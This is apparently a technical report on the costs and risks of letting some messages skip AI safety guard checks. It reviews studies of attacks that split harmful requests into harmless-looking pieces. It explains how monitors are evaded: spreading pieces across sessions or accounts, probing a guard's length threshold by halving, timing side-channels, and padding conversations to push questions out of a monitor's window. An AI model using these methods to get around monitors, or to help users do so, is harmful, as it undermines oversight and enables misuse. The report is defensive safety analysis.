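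A service can also cache verdicts. Many short messages are identical, so a stateless guard needs to judge "thanks" only once per version. Caching would save much of what the short-message exemption saves, and new short messages would still go to the guard. It wouldn't suit a stateful monitor, which has to interpret a message like "yes, do that" in light of what came before.

A GPU that handles verdicts one at a time instead of in batches wastes most of its capacity. In Manohararajah and Thangarasa's measurements, a B300 serving twelve conversations at once generated about seven times as many tokens per second as it did serving one. Each user waited longer, about 41 ms for a 14-token verdict instead of 27 ms. The extra delay is worthwhile for a busy service, but a small one may never have twelve messages to check at once.

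Batching also shows why the formula can overstate the saving for a company that runs its own guard. If the bakery rents one GPU by the month and uses a third of its capacity, skipping 40% of the checks leaves the rent unchanged. The exemption saves money only when the bakery can give up a GPU or use it for other work.

**Shorter verdicts and size limits.** Uber's guard outputs a single token, allow or block, while the guards that Manohararajah and Thangarasa describe output 10 to 15, so Uber's service gets no category or explanation to help it review a decision. Uber also rejects inputs over a set length, about 2.1% of production traffic, before they reach a GPU. This limits the compute spent on long inputs without letting them through unscreened.

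**Scoring less often.** With *PGuard*'s option to skip tokens, scoring a reply every ten tokens removes about 90% of the scoring work. Two of its three versions still update the guard's memory at every token, so skipped tokens can affect the next score. The third has no such memory and scores each position on its own. Scoring less often delays detection, so several harmful tokens may reach the user before the next score. Even without skipping, the guard adds only 0.82% to 2.26% to the total time on a model with 122 billion parameters. A different design, *ADTGuard* (2026), scores every token and takes about 2.3 ms for each on a much smaller model, or nearly half a second over a 200-token reply, so less frequent scoring could save more there.

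**Parallel checks.** Khatri and colleagues explain that when separate guards run before and after the main model, their times add up, along with the network trips. When a check runs at the same time as the model, the user waits only for whichever takes longer. Suppose the bakery's guard takes 40 ms and the main model needs 300 ms to produce its first word. The customer waits 340 ms if they run in sequence and 300 ms if they run in parallel. Running the guard in parallel therefore reduces dᵢ to zero, so exempting a message would no longer save any time.

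Running the guard alongside the main model saves no computing, however. *HE-Guardrail* (2026), which tested guards on encrypted text, found that this added no delay but used computing and memory on a second GPU. The main model also starts work on messages that the guard then blocks, which for the bakery would be 189 in 10,000. An agent has to hold its tool calls until the guard has finished, or it could act on a message the guard is about to reject. Replies are harder to check in parallel because, as Artificial Analysis notes, the service may have to hold back text until the guard has checked it.

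With **asynchronous checks**, the service answers first and checks later, so the user doesn't wait and the guard can run whenever computing is cheap. AWS halves the price of gpt-oss-safeguard for work submitted in batches. If the bakery exempted its short messages from the live check and screened them overnight at half price, every message would eventually be screened, and the bakery would save 14.9% of its screening cost, compared with 29.8% if it never screened the short messages.

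An asynchronous check would return its verdict too late to stop the output or action it reviewed. A customer would already have the recipe, and the check couldn't recall an email that an agent had already sent. Pal and colleagues ruled out asynchronous checks at Uber because both of their guards have to be able to block. According to Manohararajah and Thangarasa, OpenAI sometimes runs its slower reasoning monitor asynchronously to keep delays low. Asynchronous checks work best where a late response still helps, for example by closing an account before its owner tries again.

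### Who pays for the check

The person who decides on an exemption doesn't always pay for the check. Claude Code's auto mode uses extra tokens whenever its classifier reviews a tool call. On 7 August 2026 Anthropic stopped charging Pro, Max, Ultra and Team users for those tokens. It planned to do the same within about a month for Enterprise customers and people who use Claude through its API or other companies' clouds.

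Before that change, a subscriber who wrote a rule letting a command skip the classifier also saved a few tokens. Now Anthropic saves those tokens, and the subscriber saves only a little time. This gives users less reason to write their own exemptions and Anthropic more reason to keep its built-in ones, such as the one for edits inside a project folder.

The incentives are reversed with AWS and Cloudflare. Their customers pay for each check and also choose much of what gets checked, so a developer who leaves part of a prompt untagged lowers their next bill. The developer's users bear most of the delay and false alarms, and if the skipped check would have caught something harmful, the harm may fall on someone who has never used the service.

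## How splitting a request exploits an exemption, and when the exemption matters

An exemption weakens security only if the skipped check would have caught the attack. The security lost is the difference between the attacker's chance of success with the exemption and the chance when the same system checks everything. Some splitting attacks succeed either way, and removing the exemption wouldn't fix that weakness, though it is real.

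### Six short questions and four designs

Suppose the bakery's customer asks six short questions about flour, butter, oven temperature and so on, then works out the house cake from the answers. Every question is short enough to qualify for the exemption. The bakery might have any of four designs:

- a stateless check on every message
- a stateless check that skips short messages
- a stateful monitor that still receives the short messages, although they skip the stateless check
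- a stateful monitor that never receives the short messages

If a stateless check flags each question independently with probability f, the chance of at least one flag in n questions is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. When the questions look exactly like honest ones, f is the false-positive rate. A plausible value is 0.1%, the refusal rate on ordinary conversations that Cunningham and colleagues used to set their thresholds. The check then flags at least one of the six questions in 0.6% of attempts. Exempting them raises the customer's chance of getting through from 99.4% to 100%, so the exemption gives up almost no protection. The few catches it gives up are luck, since an honest home baker who asked the same six questions would be flagged just as often.

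Suppose a stateful monitor catches 93% of these attempts, which is in line with published tests of monitors that can use the whole conversation. If the monitor still receives the short messages, skipping the stateless check hardly matters, because using both would catch only 93.04%. But if the exemption also keeps those messages from the monitor, the customer's chance of success rises from 7% to 100%.

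The last column of the table covers text splitting, with the customer sending one request as four short fragments.

| Design | Share of six-question attempts caught | What the input check or monitor reads of the four fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless check, no exemption | 0.6% | Each fragment alone |
| Stateless check, short messages exempt | 0% | Nothing |
| Stateful monitor, short messages kept | 93% | All four together |
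| Stateful monitor, short messages dropped | 0% | Nothing |

The customer doesn't have to shorten every question. Suppose, for simplicity, that the monitor catches 93% of attempts when it screens at least four of the six questions, and none when it screens fewer. Shortening three questions is then enough to hide the attempt.

A customer who doesn't know about the rule benefits too. If each of her questions has a 40% chance of being short, like the bakery's messages in general, the monitor receives at least four of the six only 54% of the time, so it catches 51% of attempts instead of 93%.

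A service can end up with the fourth design by accident. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tests a monitor that scores every message a user sends, keeps up to 30 of the most suspicious, and has a language model judge them together. An exempt message would have no score, so it could never be among those 30, even though the exemption was written only for the stateless check.

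An off-the-shelf guard model scored only 0.60 at telling pieces of harmful questions from pieces of acceptable ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A larger model, Llama-3-70B, improved from 0.71 to 0.86 when it judged a user's stored messages together.

### Checks that recognise a single piece

The 0.6% figure assumes that the pieces look perfectly ordinary, and often they don't. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) had a language model split 253 harmful tasks for AI agents into three to nine pieces each, averaging six. Three guard models, given each piece on its own, labelled about 97% of the pieces benign.

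If f is 3%, a guard flags at least one of six pieces in about 17% of attempts. That figure would be lower if a few badly split tasks accounted for most of the flags, or if the attacker reworded blocked pieces, which the model in this study had no chance to do. Still, an exemption from such a guard could have an effect much larger than 0.6 percentage points.

A stateless check can do better still when it reads what an agent does. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors on simulated conversations in which an agent carries out a harmful task piece by piece. A monitor given only the agent's current message, with no memory of earlier ones, caught 78% of these conversations, and one given the whole conversation caught 96%. Exempting the agent's messages from the single-message monitor could therefore lower its detection rate by up to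 78 percentage points.

Two features of the test help explain the high figure. In many of the conversations, the agent did something plainly harmful several requests before the last one, so its own message revealed the task even if the user's request looked innocent. The researchers also let each monitor flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. That is a hundred times the 0.1% used above, and a bakery whose monitor interrupted that many would soon turn it off.

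The team therefore needs to measure how often the skipped check catches pieces at its actual threshold, because knowing that the check is stateless isn't enough.

### Text splitting has to come together in one context

A customer who splits the wording of her request into fragments must get all of them, and the instruction to combine them, into the same conversation. If the attack works, the model replies with the recipe itself. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) points out that such attacks still depend on the model producing a forbidden output, which a check on replies can block.

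Suppose an attacker sends "house", "cake" and "recipe" in three short messages, then asks in a fourth for an answer to the combined request. A stateless monitor that covers every message checks each one separately, though it may flag the last for its odd instruction. If short messages are exempt, it skips all four. A stateful monitor can combine the words as easily as the model can if it receives the messages, but under the exemption it receives an empty conversation.

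If she puts everything in one long message instead, the short-message rule doesn't apply. She would need a different exemption, such as a size limit that leaves the end of a long document unscreened.

Exempting short messages from the input check does limited damage if a separate check still screens replies. The damage is much greater if the reply to a short message also goes unchecked. That could happen if the bakery used one check for the prompt and reply together, as Cunningham and colleagues do, and skipped it whenever the latest message was short.

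Omitting short messages from the input to a reply check can also weaken that check, even if it still runs on every reply. If the customer uses a short message to define code names for the ingredients, the check screens the reply without those definitions.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) prove a general version of this problem. If the user may know a way of decoding replies that isn't built into the check, any permitted reply could be a forbidden one in disguise. A check guaranteed to stop every disguised reply would have to block everything, and real checks aren't designed to provide that guarantee.

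### Task decomposition can be spread out

When the questions are separate, the customer combines the answers outside the service. The 2023 paper calls this a mosaic prompt and describes the forbidden result as w = S({e₁, …, eₙ}), where the e's are permitted answers and S is the structure that joins them. The customer can collect each answer in a new conversation without revealing S, so no single conversation contains the whole request.

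She can also use more than one company. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) gave the difficult but innocent parts of a task to a strong model with good safeguards, and the easy but harmful parts to a weaker model that would comply. Together, the models could do things that neither would or could do alone. In the bakery's case, the customer might ask its assistant why a sponge collapses and ask another company's chatbot everything else. The bakery would not see those other questions under any of the four designs, so the exemption makes no difference to them.

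Real attackers have spread their work in similar ways. OpenAI's *Operation "ScopeCreep"* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses and used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes another developer who, after the model refused direct requests, asked for components and probably assembled them elsewhere. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Talos, Cisco's security research group, found in attackers' prompt logs that splitting tasks across sessions got past safeguards.

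OpenAI caught both developers and banned their accounts. It says it looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single interactions. Finding those patterns requires a record of the interactions. An exemption can skip a check and leave that record intact, but if it also keeps messages out of the log, the record will lack evidence an investigator might need.

Some useful evidence comes from outside the messages. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a campaign to copy Claude's abilities through many coordinated accounts. Shared payment methods and timing helped reveal the coordination. Exempting messages from being read needn't affect this kind of detection.

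Spreading questions over accounts also makes a short-message exemption harder to use. Within one conversation the customer can write "and the oven?", because her earlier messages identify the cake. From a new account she has to describe the cake again, which may make the question too long to qualify. The short-message exemption helps her most when she stays in one conversation, where a stateful monitor would have been most likely to catch her. An exemption for cooking questions works equally well from any account, because each question is still about cooking.

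### Forcing an answer and inferring one

Glukhov and colleagues (2025) formally explain why the two kinds of splitting need different defences. A *security adversary* tries to force the model to produce a forbidden output. An attempt scores 1 if the output is in the forbidden set and 0 if it isn't, so a perfect check on outputs would defeat this adversary. An *inferential adversary* tries to work out forbidden knowledge from answers that are each permitted, so the researchers measure how much the adversary learns.

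Let q be the forbidden question, a* its correct answer, and h everything the adversary has collected from the model. Write p(a*|q) for the adversary's confidence in the correct answer beforehand, and p(a*|h, q) for the confidence afterwards. The leakage is

L = p(a*|h, q) × log[p(a*|h, q) / p(a*|q)]

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the adversary has become. The factor in front gives more weight to adversaries who end up nearly certain. Going from 10% to 90% and going from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold increases, but with natural logarithms the first gives a leakage of 1.98 and the second only 0.02, because the second adversary still knows almost nothing. If several answers would be harmful, the full measure adds up the leakage for each.

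Suppose the secret is which of four fats the house cake contains. The customer starts out 25% confident in the right one. An answer about texture raises her confidence to 40%, a leakage of 0.19. After six answers she is 90% confident and the total leakage is 1.15, though no answer has named the fat.

The researchers also prove a limit on how leakage accumulates. If a safeguard keeps the expected leakage from any one response to at most ε, then k responses leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between them. That term is zero under some conditions, such as when the model's answers are independent given what the adversary already believed. In that case, keeping six answers to a total of at most 0.3 means holding each one to 0.05. A safeguard that strict would also withhold a lot from honest bakers asking about butter, and they prove that some trade-off of this sort is unavoidable.

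Ordinary guard models don't calculate leakage, and couldn't easily, because it depends on what the user already knows. Leakage is more useful for testing. A team can have a small model answer forbidden questions before and after it consults the service, as the researchers did with multiple-choice questions. The team can then repeat the test with the exemption switched on.

It also shows why length is a poor guide to risk, since a one-word answer can reveal which fat is in the cake. In an extreme case from the 2023 paper, a model with only two permitted replies could still reveal any text, one binary digit at a time. A recipe of 1,000 characters at eight bits each would take 8,000 replies. This would be slow, and the opening instructions would be long enough for an input check to read, but every reply would look trivial.

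### What splitting costs the attacker

The number of questions is usually a small obstacle for an attacker. Brown and colleagues allowed their attacks 12 calls to the strong model for each task, which a customer could send in a few minutes.

Hiding from a monitor can take many extra messages. Suppose a monitor reads the latest 30 messages and detects an attack only if they include four of the customer's six questions. She can evade it by putting nine harmless messages between each question and the next, 45 in all. If an exemption hides short messages from the monitor, she only has to shorten three questions. An exemption can make an attack much easier even if the attack was already possible.

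Lack of knowledge is a bigger obstacle. The 2023 paper acknowledges that a mosaic prompt works only if the user knows which pieces to ask for and how they fit together. A model will print any letter of the alphabet, but a customer who could put the letters in the right order to spell out a recipe would already have the recipe. An experienced baker can divide the problem into questions about flour, fat and heat, while a beginner might ask the wrong questions.

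Another model can supply some of that skill. In *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Salem, 2026), an unrestricted model on the attacker's own computer divided up tasks, consulted a stronger commercial model and combined the answers. With help from GPT-5.5, Gemma-4-31B completed 8 of 14 cybersecurity exercises that it couldn't do alone, while the smaller Gemma-4-12B completed only 2 of 21. Size isn't the only factor, though. Muse-Glimmer-30B, which is nearly as large as Gemma-4-31B, completed none of the tasks in another security set.

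A little training can make a weak model better at dividing up questions. Brown and colleagues trained a small model on 700 harmless examples of this task, which took 40 minutes on eight data-centre GPUs. This training, combined with splitting requests into more pieces, raised the attack's success against most of the models they tested. The need for knowledge therefore protects a service better against casual misuse than against someone who can run and train models.

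Using many accounts also has drawbacks for an attacker. Brown and colleagues note that each account may need a new email address, payment method or identity check, and that constantly switching between accounts can look suspicious. A service that lets anyone chat without an account loses most of this protection.

### Whether a secret exemption is safe

Keeping an exemption secret has some value, because attackers adapt to what they read. OpenAI reports that one scam network asked ChatGPT to remove long dashes from its text, apparently because people had been discussing them online as a sign of AI writing. Publishing an exemption would probably lead someone to exploit it sooner.

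But the customer in the earlier example lowered the monitor's catch rate from 93% to 51% without knowing the rule, because a split-up task contains many follow-up questions, which are naturally short. Keeping the rule secret prevents only the further fall from 51% to zero.

A customer can also find the rule by experiment. She needs a harmless message that the guard blocks every time it runs, and that she can pad or trim without changing its meaning. If messages below some length between 1 and 50 words skip the guard, she can find that length in about six tries by halving the range each time. Her tests look like ordinary false alarms to the bakery.

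Response times can also reveal the rule. If the check adds 40 ms and other delays vary with a standard deviation of 200 ms, about 200 messages on each side of the limit would be enough to detect the difference at two standard errors. Running the check in parallel with the main model would remove this clue, but not the first one. Rules can also leak, as happened with the limit on security checks in Claude Code's source code, and one person who finds a rule can tell everyone else.

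The bakery should therefore estimate how much its exemption weakens the monitor, assuming that customers know the rule. If it must exempt 40% of messages from monitoring, it could at least choose them at random. A customer who knew about the random rule would still face the 51% catch rate on a single attempt, because she couldn't choose which of her questions the monitor skipped.

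## What studies of decomposition attacks have measured

The bakery's figures for splitting attacks were assumptions, but researchers have measured some of the quantities behind them. These include how often a model answers the pieces of a request that it would refuse as a whole, and how often the combined answers achieve the harmful goal. Most of these experiments had no guard model between the attacker and the main model, so the only protection was the main model's refusals and anything its provider ran in the background.

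The results therefore fairly represent an attack whose pieces are all exempt from screening. To work out how much protection an exemption removes, a team would also need the success rate with screening on, which few researchers measured.

### Models answer the pieces of requests they refuse whole

*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* introduces DecomposedHarm, the largest collection of split tasks. It has 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models, each paired with a version split into harmless-looking steps. Attacks on GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded 87% of the time on average. Pramod and colleagues reused the 582 harmful agent tasks and counted three to thirteen steps in each, with a median of seven.

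The steps arrived in one conversation, and a separate monitor that judged them cumulatively stopped 93% of the attacks, so the model could have worked out where they were leading. If an exemption keeps messages from a stateful monitor, a team can't count on the main model's refusals to stop the attacks that the monitor would have caught.

Newer models refuse more of the pieces, but still only a small share. The evidence comes from DecompBench, a set of 253 agent tasks that Kothamasu and colleagues had GPT-4o split into pieces. The tasks involve databases, code repositories, file storage and chat, and cover eight kinds of harm, from data theft to financial crime. The researchers gave each agent the whole task and, separately, the pieces one at a time. They cleared the conversation after each piece to imitate an attacker with several accounts. An attack counted as successful only if the agent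 met every condition on the task's checklist, such as a particular record appearing in a database.

| Agent | Refused the whole task | Refused at least one piece | Success on whole tasks | Success on split tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
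| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.6-sol completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Extra refusals can explain only about half of the gap between the OpenAI models and a third of the gap between the Anthropic models. The researchers attribute the rest to overthinking. Across the seven agents, 68% to 97% of failed attempts on split tasks came from ordinary mistakes, such as malformed commands. A later model that makes fewer of these mistakes will complete more split tasks unless it also refuses more, so the mistakes aren't a safeguard. No study here covers OpenAI's GPT-6 models.

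The pieces were connected only through the files and records that earlier pieces had changed, not through a shared conversation. A check that exempts inputs by tool type, and so skips file contents and tool results, may miss that connection.

### Many pieces still look suspicious

It is hard to split a dangerous question into pieces that look harmless. Brown and colleagues had a small model split dangerous biology questions, and GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the pieces, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 42%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of an existing set of questions on hazardous topics, so something about the pieces besides their subject made them look more harmful than ordinary questions.

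In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split 600 harmful goals into five questions each and sent every question to eight models in a fresh session. On average, the models answered 90% of the questions without refusal. GPT-5.2 answered only 79% in full, answered 19% in part, and refused 2% outright. If its responses to the five questions were independent, about 69% of attempts would run into at least one full or partial refusal.

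Partial refusals did little to stop the attack, since the fragments GPT-5.2 provided were still useful when combined. But a guard model could use the same warning signs to trigger closer inspection. A stateless check as sensitive as GPT-5.2 would detect something suspicious in most attempts, and exempting the pieces from screening would lose those warnings. These refusal rates don't show how many honest customers such a check would also flag.

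Because Brown and colleagues required each piece to make sense on its own, many pieces may have been too long for a short-message exemption. Nobody has reported how much the success rate would fall if the pieces were shorter.

Putting the pieces in separate sessions also helps the attacker. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tested two harmful goals on nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol. The steps were sent in a single message, over several turns of one conversation, or in a separate session for each step. Each combination was run 20 times, for a total of 1,080 runs. The models were accessed through GitHub Copilot, so the results reflect any screening that ran there. A run succeeded if it earned at least half the points on a checklist for the goal. The success rate was 18.7% with one message, 26% with one conversation and 37.4% with separate sessions.

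The 11-point rise from one conversation to separate sessions is the most relevant result here, because in a new session the main model can't see earlier pieces, much as a monitor may not see pieces that are exempt from screening.

The average covers large differences between models. Splitting made no meaningful difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.6-sol produced none of the harmful components on either checklist, though it completed 48% of DecompBench's split tasks. A model's resistance evidently depends heavily on the task. Isak and Dressman acknowledge that two goals are too few to rank models.

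### How much the attacker gains

An answer to a split request isn't necessarily dangerous. The attacker might have found the same thing with a search engine, or with an unrestricted model on their own computer. Brown and colleagues built a set of questions, *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*, to measure what the guarded model adds. For a set of tasks T, they define uplift as

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

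r_attack is the share of tasks the attacker completes with help from the strong, safeguarded model, and r_weak is the share that a weak model without safeguards completes alone.

A study can only find uplift on tasks that are too hard for the weak model. The researchers had GPT-4.1 write thousands of multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology. They first kept the 4,042 questions whose answers several strong models agreed on, then the 1,227 of those that a safety-trained Claude model refused, and finally the 50 that weaker open models got wrong in at least four of five runs.

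When asked these questions directly, GPT-5 scored 1.3%, because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, reached 18.7%. Splitting reached 45.3%, or 50.6% with a model trained to split questions well. But on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which refused far fewer of the questions, jailbreaks did better than splitting (88.7% versus 82.0%).

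GPT-5's help accounts for only about 20 percentage points of the 50.6% score. The attacker's own model, Qwen2.5-7B, combined the answers, and it scored between 28% and 33% when it also answered the pieces itself.

Attackers with better models of their own may gain even less. Qwen3-235B, an open model, scored 73% alone and 73% with GPT-5's help. On these questions, someone who could run Qwen3-235B would have gained nothing from an exemption that let inputs skip GPT-5's screening, however good that screening was. Help from Gemini 2.5 Pro still added 12 points. Llama-3.1-405B gained 37 points from GPT-5's help, partly because Llama refused some questions when asked directly. An attacker can train refusals out of an open model.

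With only 50 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points from the choice of questions alone, so the difference between the two splitting methods could easily be chance. The answer key contains only the answers the strong models agreed on. The difficulty filter used weak models rather than a person with a search engine, so the uplift over a web search is unknown. The uplift was smaller on 15 cybersecurity questions made the same way, partly because the models refused fewer of them in the first place.

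DecompBench includes a weaker comparison. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model with its refusals removed completed none of the 253 whole tasks, so the tasks aren't trivial, but much better open models exist. GLM-5.3 completed 53% of the split tasks, more than GPT-5.6-sol or Claude Opus 5 and about 15 percentage points less than the best closed model. Anyone who runs a copy of GLM-5.3 can leave out the screening. For tasks like these, an exemption at one company may matter less than the open models an attacker can already download.

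Both kinds of model have improved since Brown and colleagues ran their tests, so the uplift could have grown or shrunk. In Salem's cybersecurity exercises, described earlier, GPT-5.5 still helped a strong open model finish work that the open model couldn't do alone.

Liao and colleagues argue that better models make splitting more dangerous. Within the Qwen and Gemma families, larger models' answers often combined into something more useful for the harmful goal. The researchers also prove a bound. Let R be the probability that a model's answers to k questions combine into something forbidden, and R* the same probability for an ideal model that reproduces its training data's patterns exactly. If Δₙ is the average divergence between the two models' answers to one question, then

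|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔₙ / 2)

As models improve, Δₙ shrinks and R must approach R*. If the training data contains all the parts of a dangerous answer, R* may be high, and a better model will have that risk too. The theorem predicts no danger if the data doesn't contain those parts.

The bound is very loose, however. With five questions, it reaches 1 when Δₙ is 0.4, and beyond that it rules nothing out. Real models probably exceed 0.4, which is a tiny divergence over a whole answer of several hundred tokens, so the comparisons within model families are better evidence than the theorem.

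### How researchers decide that an attack worked

Many of these results depend on another language model's judgments. In DecompBench, software alone checks about three-quarters of the conditions. GPT-4o judges the other 259, about one per task, and its judgments matched one researcher's on 91% of a sample. If 9% of the 259 judgments were wrong, at most about 22 tasks would change outcome, or about 9 percentage points. That could reorder some agents in the table, but it couldn't account for a rise from 0% to 43%.

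The model that judged every run in Isak and Dressman's experiment sometimes gave a point for a feature of a web page even though, by its own scoring, the main model had never made the page. Such points weren't enough for a success on their own, but they could push a borderline run over the 50% threshold. Isak and Dressman also say that this threshold is a convention and that a different one would change the rates.

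For their main result, Liao and colleagues had four models compare pairs of combined answers, so they didn't need a threshold. Comparing two answers is easier than scoring each one, but a ranking doesn't show whether even the top answer would work in practice.

Sun and colleagues built 91 tasks that models refuse when asked to do them whole. Together, the tasks need 365 separate pieces of functionality, each with its own automated test. But their headline success rate counts a task as complete once the service has allowed every request the attacker needs, assuming that each answer is perfect. By that measure, an attacker who learned from which requests were allowed succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who followed a fixed plan. The share of attacks that produce a working result can't be higher than these rates and is probably lower.

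The comparison between the two attackers is still useful to someone considering an exemption, because the attacker who adapted knew only which requests the defence had allowed or blocked. A customer probing the bakery's length limit gets the same information.

### Benchmark tasks split unusually well

Researchers choose tasks that suit the attack. Kothamasu and colleagues built DecompBench from 101 handwritten templates, each for a task that requires a chain of actions. This makes it a demanding test, but real attackers' goals may be harder to split up.

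The same researchers tested three agents on MT-AgentRisk, an earlier collection of 365 tasks adapted from other benchmarks. Splitting raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate by 13 points, from 31.8% to 44.7%, and GPT-5-mini's by 16 points. On DecompBench, both rates had risen by 68 points. The gains on MT-AgentRisk were smaller partly because the agents refused only about half of its tasks when they received them whole, so splitting had fewer refusals to avoid.

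*Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses* has a similar bias because it keeps only questions that a safety-trained model refuses. When Brown and colleagues tried splitting questions that the strong model would answer anyway, accuracy fell. An attacker therefore has a reason to split a request only when the whole request would fail. If an exemption lets the whole request through and the main model doesn't refuse it, the attacker doesn't need to split it.

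A team that uses DecompBench's 68% in its own risk estimate assumes that every attacker's goal can be split like a benchmark task, and that every attacker can split it as well as GPT-4o. The bakery's beginner would split a goal less well because they don't know which questions to ask.

### Text splitting makes the model less capable

Text splitting has fewer published measurements. The main ones come from Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, who reported in January 2026 that it had defeated a system that screened every message. By splitting a request, attackers got it past a classifier that read only the prompt. They also had the model disguise answers that a second classifier, which read only the reply, would have caught.

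Anthropic had paid people to attack this system, and they found 13 serious weaknesses in about 695,000 queries. A weakness was serious if it produced answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. These counts include every kind of attack and don't separate out those that depended on splitting. Models graded the answers here too.

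The attacks also made the model much less capable. The researchers tested two of them on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4's score fell from its normal 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. The model kept about half of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and about 15% under the second.

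Both attacks also disguised the reply, which contributed to those losses. Nobody has tested how much of the loss came from the disguise and how much from splitting. If the bakery doesn't screen replies to exempt messages, its attacker no longer needs a disguise, and the model may keep more of its ability. An exemption could then improve the quality of a harmful answer as well as the chance of getting one. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that attackers can probably find versions that reduce the model's ability less, given how much the two attacks differed.

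### Splitting in real misuse

Other real attackers have split tasks, besides the malware developers that OpenAI banned. Brown et al. and Kothamasu et al. cite an espionage campaign, described by Anthropic in November 2025, in which the attackers divided their intrusions into many requests that each looked plausible alone. Anthropic identified and banned the accounts involved. Brown et al. also describe people who used language models at every stage of applying for remote jobs under false identities.

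Another of Brown and colleagues' examples is less convincing. A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT several separate questions, as people planning something complicated usually do. Nothing in their account of the case suggests that he divided a request to avoid a refusal.

Readers can't calculate a success rate from the reports, because companies describe the attackers they caught and don't know how many they missed. Nothing in the reports indicates that a skipped check changed the outcome in any of these cases.

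An attacker can sometimes leave the splitting to the target system. In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, Ahad, Hossain and colleagues found that in 10 of 14 scenarios, software coordinating several agents turned routine-sounding office requests into plans that broke company policy, although every step passed the checks.

### No published test switches an exemption on and off

No published study appears to have measured an exemption's effect directly, by sending the same split requests through the same system with the exemption on and then off. Two experiments come fairly close, but both used whole requests or ordinary tool calls.

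*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* compares a system with and without its review of replies. The review covered 79 of 970 requests (8.1%) and blocked 13 replies, seven harmful and six harmless. Both versions left replies to prompts with low risk scores unreviewed, so the experiment measured the value of reviewing the other replies but not the effect of the exemption.

The guardrail for tool calls in *Influence Is Not Authority* (2026) automatically passes some calls when they match a reference and sends nearly all the others to a stricter review. The review blocked 85% of the unauthorised calls that reached it. But the guardrail automatically passed 138 of 240 unauthorised calls, compared with 70 of 240 authorised ones, so it blocked only 87 unauthorised calls, or 36%.

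If the review had blocked 85% of all 240 calls, it would have stopped about 204. That estimate is generous, since the calls that took the shortcut may have been harder to judge. The test also used only 24 base scenarios, and the review performed poorly, blocking 66% of the authorised calls it received. Even so, the shortcut let through about twice as many unauthorised calls as authorised ones, so it is not safe to assume that inputs qualifying for an exemption will mostly be harmless.

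Cunningham and colleagues report that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure worked as jailbreaks during development, but they give no figures.

The most sensitive of the three guard models flagged about 53 of DecompBench's 1,522 pieces. Even if each flagged piece belonged to a different task, exempting the pieces from that guard could raise the attack success rate by at most 21 percentage points. The true increase is probably lower, because some of those attacks would have failed anyway.

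The more attacks a check catches, the more an exemption from it can let through. In Isak and Dressman's tests, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks. Pramod and colleagues' monitor caught 78% when it saw only the agent's current message, though with a much higher tolerance for false alarms than the bakery could accept. The maximum loss in detection from an exemption therefore varies nearly fourfold across these three tests, and the bakery can't tell where it falls in that range until it runs its own guard on split requests.

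## Running a cheap check on everything instead of exempting

The bakery can avoid much of that uncertainty by making the check cheaper and running it on every message. A cascade does this, and it can cost less than the exemption.

### What a cascade costs and what it misses

A cascade handles each message in up to three steps:

1. A cheap first check reads the message and gives it a score.
2. If the score is below a threshold, the message goes through.
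3. Otherwise a more expensive second check reads the message and decides whether to block it.

The average cost per message is

C = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ is the cost of the second, and e is the escalation rate. In a cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, the first check cost about a third as much as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second check costs 1 unit, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per message. The first check accounts for 77% of that, so the best way to save more is to find a cheaper first check.

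Suppose the bakery uses its present guard as the second check, and every call to it costs the same. Exempting the short messages, which make up 40% of the traffic, reduces the average cost from 1 unit to 0.6. The cascade reduces it to 0.43 and still reads every message. In general, a cascade costs less than exempting a share x of the calls when

c₁ / c₂ < 1 − x − e

When x is 40% and e is 10%, the exemption is cheaper only if the first check costs more than half as much as the second.

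A cascade misses the attacks that its first check fails to escalate, plus those that the second check then passes. If the first check misses a share m₁ of attacks, and the second misses a share m₂ of those that reach it, the total is

m = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂

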